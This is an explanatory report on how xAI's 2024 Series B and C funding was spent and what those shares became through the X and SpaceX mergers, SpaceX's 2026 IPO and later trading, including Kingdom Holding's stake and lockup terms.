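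Swift (2026) thought the trial had made the antitrust phase harder for Musk, because witnesses had spent three weeks describing intense competition in AI (*Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). In July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims after all. Swift and Wilts (2026) doubted that the claims would succeed, given the judge's earlier skepticism (*Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). As of that month, no court had decided whether OpenAI's request was lawful or whether it had cost xAI any money.

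## What the money paid for and what the shares became

xAI described its plans for the money in a sentence per round and gave no amounts. In May 2024 it said the Series B would bring its first products to market, build infrastructure and speed up research. In December xAI listed much the same purposes for the Series C, but put infrastructure first.

xAI said that its Colossus supercomputer took 122 days to become fully operational and ran its first workloads 19 days after the first servers arrived. Colossus was running by September 2024, more than two months before xAI sold its first Series C shares, so that round can't have paid for the original machine, except by settling leftover bills.

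In December, xAI said it would soon double Colossus to 200,000 Nvidia chips. This fits earlier reports that the new money would buy another 100,000, although xAI did not tie the purchase to the Series C. At about $25,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $2.5 billion, less than half of the $6.0 billion round. Servers, networking, buildings and power would add a good deal to that.

### Spending in the accounts

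The best measure of actual spending comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which divides the group into space, connectivity and AI segments. The AI segment combines xAI with X. Capital expenditure in the table means spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers.

| AI segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
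| Research and development | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Operating loss | $4.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $0.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion |

The 2023 column roughly shows X by itself, because xAI was new. Nearly all of that year's loss was a $3.8 billion write-down. If X's capital expenditure stayed at its 2023 level, xAI itself spent about $5.2 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and $12.3 billion in 2025. The total, $17.4 billion, is about 45% more than the two 2024 rounds raised.

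Infrastructure took the largest part of the money, as the December announcement had suggested. Research spending also grew quickly, from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion in a year, though this figure probably includes some depreciation on chips already counted under capital expenditure. There is little evidence of a return from products. Segment revenue in 2025 was only 8% higher than in 2023, and most of it probably still came from X's advertising and subscriptions.

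Some of xAI's spending went to Tesla, another of Musk's companies. xAI bought $191 million of Megapacks, Tesla's large industrial batteries, in 2024 and another $506 million in 2025. The 2024 purchases equaled 1.5% of the $13.0 billion raised that year.

These figures don't show which round paid for what, because money from both rounds and from Grok subscriptions goes into the same pool, and the company can spend any of it on chips. The accounts only let readers compare the total raised with the total spent.

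### How long the $13.0 billion lasted

The AI segment needed about $5.5 billion in cash in 2024 and $14.5 billion in 2025. These totals combine capital expenditure with the segment's operating results, excluding depreciation and pay in shares. On that basis, operations roughly broke even in 2024 and lost about $1.7 billion in 2025. Adding the full operating loss to capital expenditure would overstate the cash needed, because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years, so some chips would be counted twice, and pay in shares uses no cash.

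On those figures, xAI would have had $7.5 billion of the 2024 money left at the end of that year. At its average 2025 spending rate, that money would have run out in early July, about six months after xAI announced the Series C.

This estimate leaves out interest and assumes that xAI spent at a steady pace through 2025. It also treats X's earnings as available to xAI in 2024, when the two were still separate companies. If X made money before interest and depreciation that year, as it probably did, xAI needed more cash than the segment figures suggest and ran out a little sooner.

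xAI raised far more in 2025 than it had in 2024. By the end of the year it had sold $4.4 billion of Series D shares and $13.5 billion of Series E shares to investors outside the group. It had also borrowed, including about $3.0 billion through notes that paid 12.5% interest. That debt cost roughly $370 million a year, whereas the 2024 shares had cost xAI nothing in dividends.

In October 2025 an xAI subsidiary made the first of three equipment lease deals with Valor Equity Partners. The other two followed in January and April 2026. Payments over the lives of the three leases total about $20.2 billion. Valor had invested in both 2024 rounds, and its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

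The group accounts for the first two deals as loans because the subsidiary in effect sold hardware to Valor and rented it back. For the second deal, the group recorded $5.4 billion of debt and committed to $6.6 billion of payments, so the financing cost about $1.3 billion.

In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX's capital expenditure on AI was $15.8 billion, according to Fortune (2026), more than the Series B and Series C raised together. Some of the resulting computing capacity serves a competitor, or soon will, because SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to provide capacity to Anthropic for a monthly fee through May 2029.

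### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

A share bought in either 2024 round went through two mergers and a stock split. In the March 2025 merger with X, xAI's shareholders exchanged their shares one for one for shares in a new parent company, while X's owners received 2.776 of the parent's common shares for each X share. The 2024 investors therefore owned a smaller percentage of a company that now included X and its debts.

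xAI sold its next two classes of preferred shares at much higher prices, $36.56 for the Series D and $75.46 for the Series E. Not all of the buyers were independent of Musk. SpaceX bought about 55 million of the 175 million Series D shares, for $2.0 billion, and Tesla agreed in January 2026 to put $2.0 billion into the Series E. Still, outside investors supplied more than two-thirds of the Series D money, and the group had sold $13.5 billion of Series E shares before Tesla signed its agreement.

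SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, giving 0.1433 of its own shares for each xAI share. In May it split each of its shares into five, so one Series B or Series C share became 0.7165 SpaceX shares.

In the merger, holders of the 2024 shares received Class A common stock with one vote per share and lost their liquidation preference and prior claim to dividends. They gave up little, because the shares were by then worth far more than the preference. Series A holders kept their voting advantage because they received Class B stock with ten votes per share.

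Employees and others who worked for the company could choose $75.46 in cash for each common or Series A share. Holders of Series B and Series C shares had no such choice, so their return depended on SpaceX's share price.

### The return at market prices

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares to the public at $135.00 each, as *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (SpaceX, 2026) confirmed on June 11. At that price, an xAI share from 2024 was worth $96.73, 8.1 times the Series B price and 4.5 times the Series C price.

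SpaceX's shares closed at $160.95 on their first day of trading, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding's SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026). They peaked at $211 within days and had lost about half of that by early August, Fortune reported. Before the market opened on December 7, they were at $134, up 1.51%, according to EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026). That implies a close of about $132.01 on Friday, December 4.

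| | SpaceX share | One 2024 xAI share | Multiple of Series B price | Multiple of Series C price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series D sale, 2025 | not applicable | $36.56 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| SpaceX merger, February 2026 | $105.32 | $75.46 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| IPO price, June 11, 2026 | $135.00 | $96.73 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| First-day close, June 12 | $160.95 | $115.32 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Peak, June | $211 | about $151 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
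| Close on December 4 | $132.01 | $94.59 | 7.9 | 4.4 |

The first row somewhat overstates what a 2024 share was worth at the time, because a Series D share carried a larger liquidation preference. The figure in the merger row is the $75.46 cash alternative divided by the number of SpaceX shares exchanged for each xAI share, adjusted for the later split.

At the December 4 price, the Series B and Series C shares, which had raised $13.0 billion, corresponded to about $81.5 billion of SpaceX stock. The Series B had returned roughly 130% a year over two and a half years, and the Series C about 110% a year over two years. Series C investors made a much smaller multiple because they had paid more per share, but they had their money at risk for less time.

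Investors who bought through special purpose vehicles earned less after fees. A $100 investment in the Series B was worth about $790 by December 4. An investor whose manager charged 2% a year and 20% of profits, the top of the usual range, would keep about $650 of that.

### Kingdom Holding's shares

Kingdom Holding is the only investor whose return can be checked, because it published the size of both purchases and later reported its SpaceX stake to the Saudi exchange. It bought roughly 52 million xAI shares for $800 million in 2024. After the mergers and the split, those would be 37.2 million SpaceX shares, worth $5.0 billion at the IPO price and $4.9 billion on December 4.

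Kingdom reported a larger holding in its filing, according to Arab News: 42.4 million shares, or 0.34% of SpaceX, worth $6.83 billion at the first-day close. The other 5.2 million shares probably came from its stake in X. Kingdom had been investing in Musk's companies or their predecessors since 2011, when it put $50 million into Twitter, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية's *من تويتر إلى SpaceX .. رهان المملكة القابضة يتضاعف 7.6 مرة* (2026).

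At the merger price, those 5.2 million shares were worth about $550 million, much less than the $1.89 billion at which Zawya had valued Kingdom's X stake in 2022. Kingdom may have sold some shares, or Prince Alwaleed may own much of the X stake personally. The filing is consistent with Kingdom having kept every xAI share it bought in 2024, but it doesn't prove this because it gives only a total.

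The 53% gain in the Arab News headline covers only the rise from the February merger to the first day of trading. It implies that Kingdom had previously valued its SpaceX shares at about $105 each, the merger price. Most of the gain on Kingdom's xAI shares came before the merger, so the 53% does not measure the return on the 2024 investments.

### How much the merger prices prove

Musk was on both sides of both mergers. He was a shareholder, director and officer of xAI and of X, and he ran SpaceX. The accounts classify both deals as transactions between companies under common control. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, so the price they agree on is some evidence of what the business is worth. That evidence is weaker when one person controls both companies.

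The IPO only partly solves this problem, because it showed what public investors would pay for the combined company but not for xAI alone. The number of SpaceX shares that xAI's investors received still depended on the February ratio of 0.1433, which was based on prices of $75.46 for an xAI share and about $527 for a pre-split SpaceX share.

Former xAI holders received about 2.2 billion SpaceX shares, adjusted for the split. Kingdom's reported percentage implies that SpaceX had about 12.5 billion shares after the IPO, so xAI's former holders owned roughly 18% of the company. That stake looks reasonable when measured by revenue, since AI supplied 17% of the group's total in 2025. A valuation based mainly on current profits would have given them much less, because AI lost $6.4 billion that year while the connectivity business, which includes Starlink satellite internet, earned $4.4 billion.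 Investors who expected AI to grow fastest might have given them more.

If the ratio had been half as large and the whole company had still been worth the same at the IPO, SpaceX would have had fewer shares, each worth about $148, and a 2024 xAI share would have brought its holder about $53. Investors in both rounds would still have made a large profit, since $53 is 4.4 times the Series B price and about 2.5 times the Series C price. These figures don't show how much of the profit came from xAI's own progress, because the investors now also held shares in a rocket and satellite company.

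### Limits on selling

These returns were mostly unrealized for the first months after the IPO. Under the terms SpaceX filed in June, existing shareholders could not sell freely for 180 days, although they could sell parts of their holdings earlier, on set dates. Some insiders were able to sell in August, when the price was far below its peak, according to Fortune (2026).

The 180-day lockup ends on December 8, 2026, but some shareholders face longer restrictions. Musk agreed not to sell for 366 days. Certain other shareholders agreed to restrictions on some of their shares until SpaceX reports its results for the second quarter of 2027, with some earlier releases. SpaceX did not name them in the terms, so it is unclear whether they include any of the large 2024 investors. *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026) describes the shares released on December 8 as the final ones held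 back, which can't be true for every shareholder.

Some investors may have sold before the IPO. Between January and March 2026, SpaceX bought back $1.4 billion of common and preferred stock from employees and outside investors. It did not say whether any of the sellers had invested in xAI's 2024 rounds.

Investors who still hold their shares may have to exchange them again. Tesla and SpaceX have each set up a special committee to consider a merger, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美股异动* (2026). Musk called the merger a good idea in October but said he would stay out of the negotiations because of his conflict of interest. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders on December 3 that the talks were continuing but had not yet produced an agreement.
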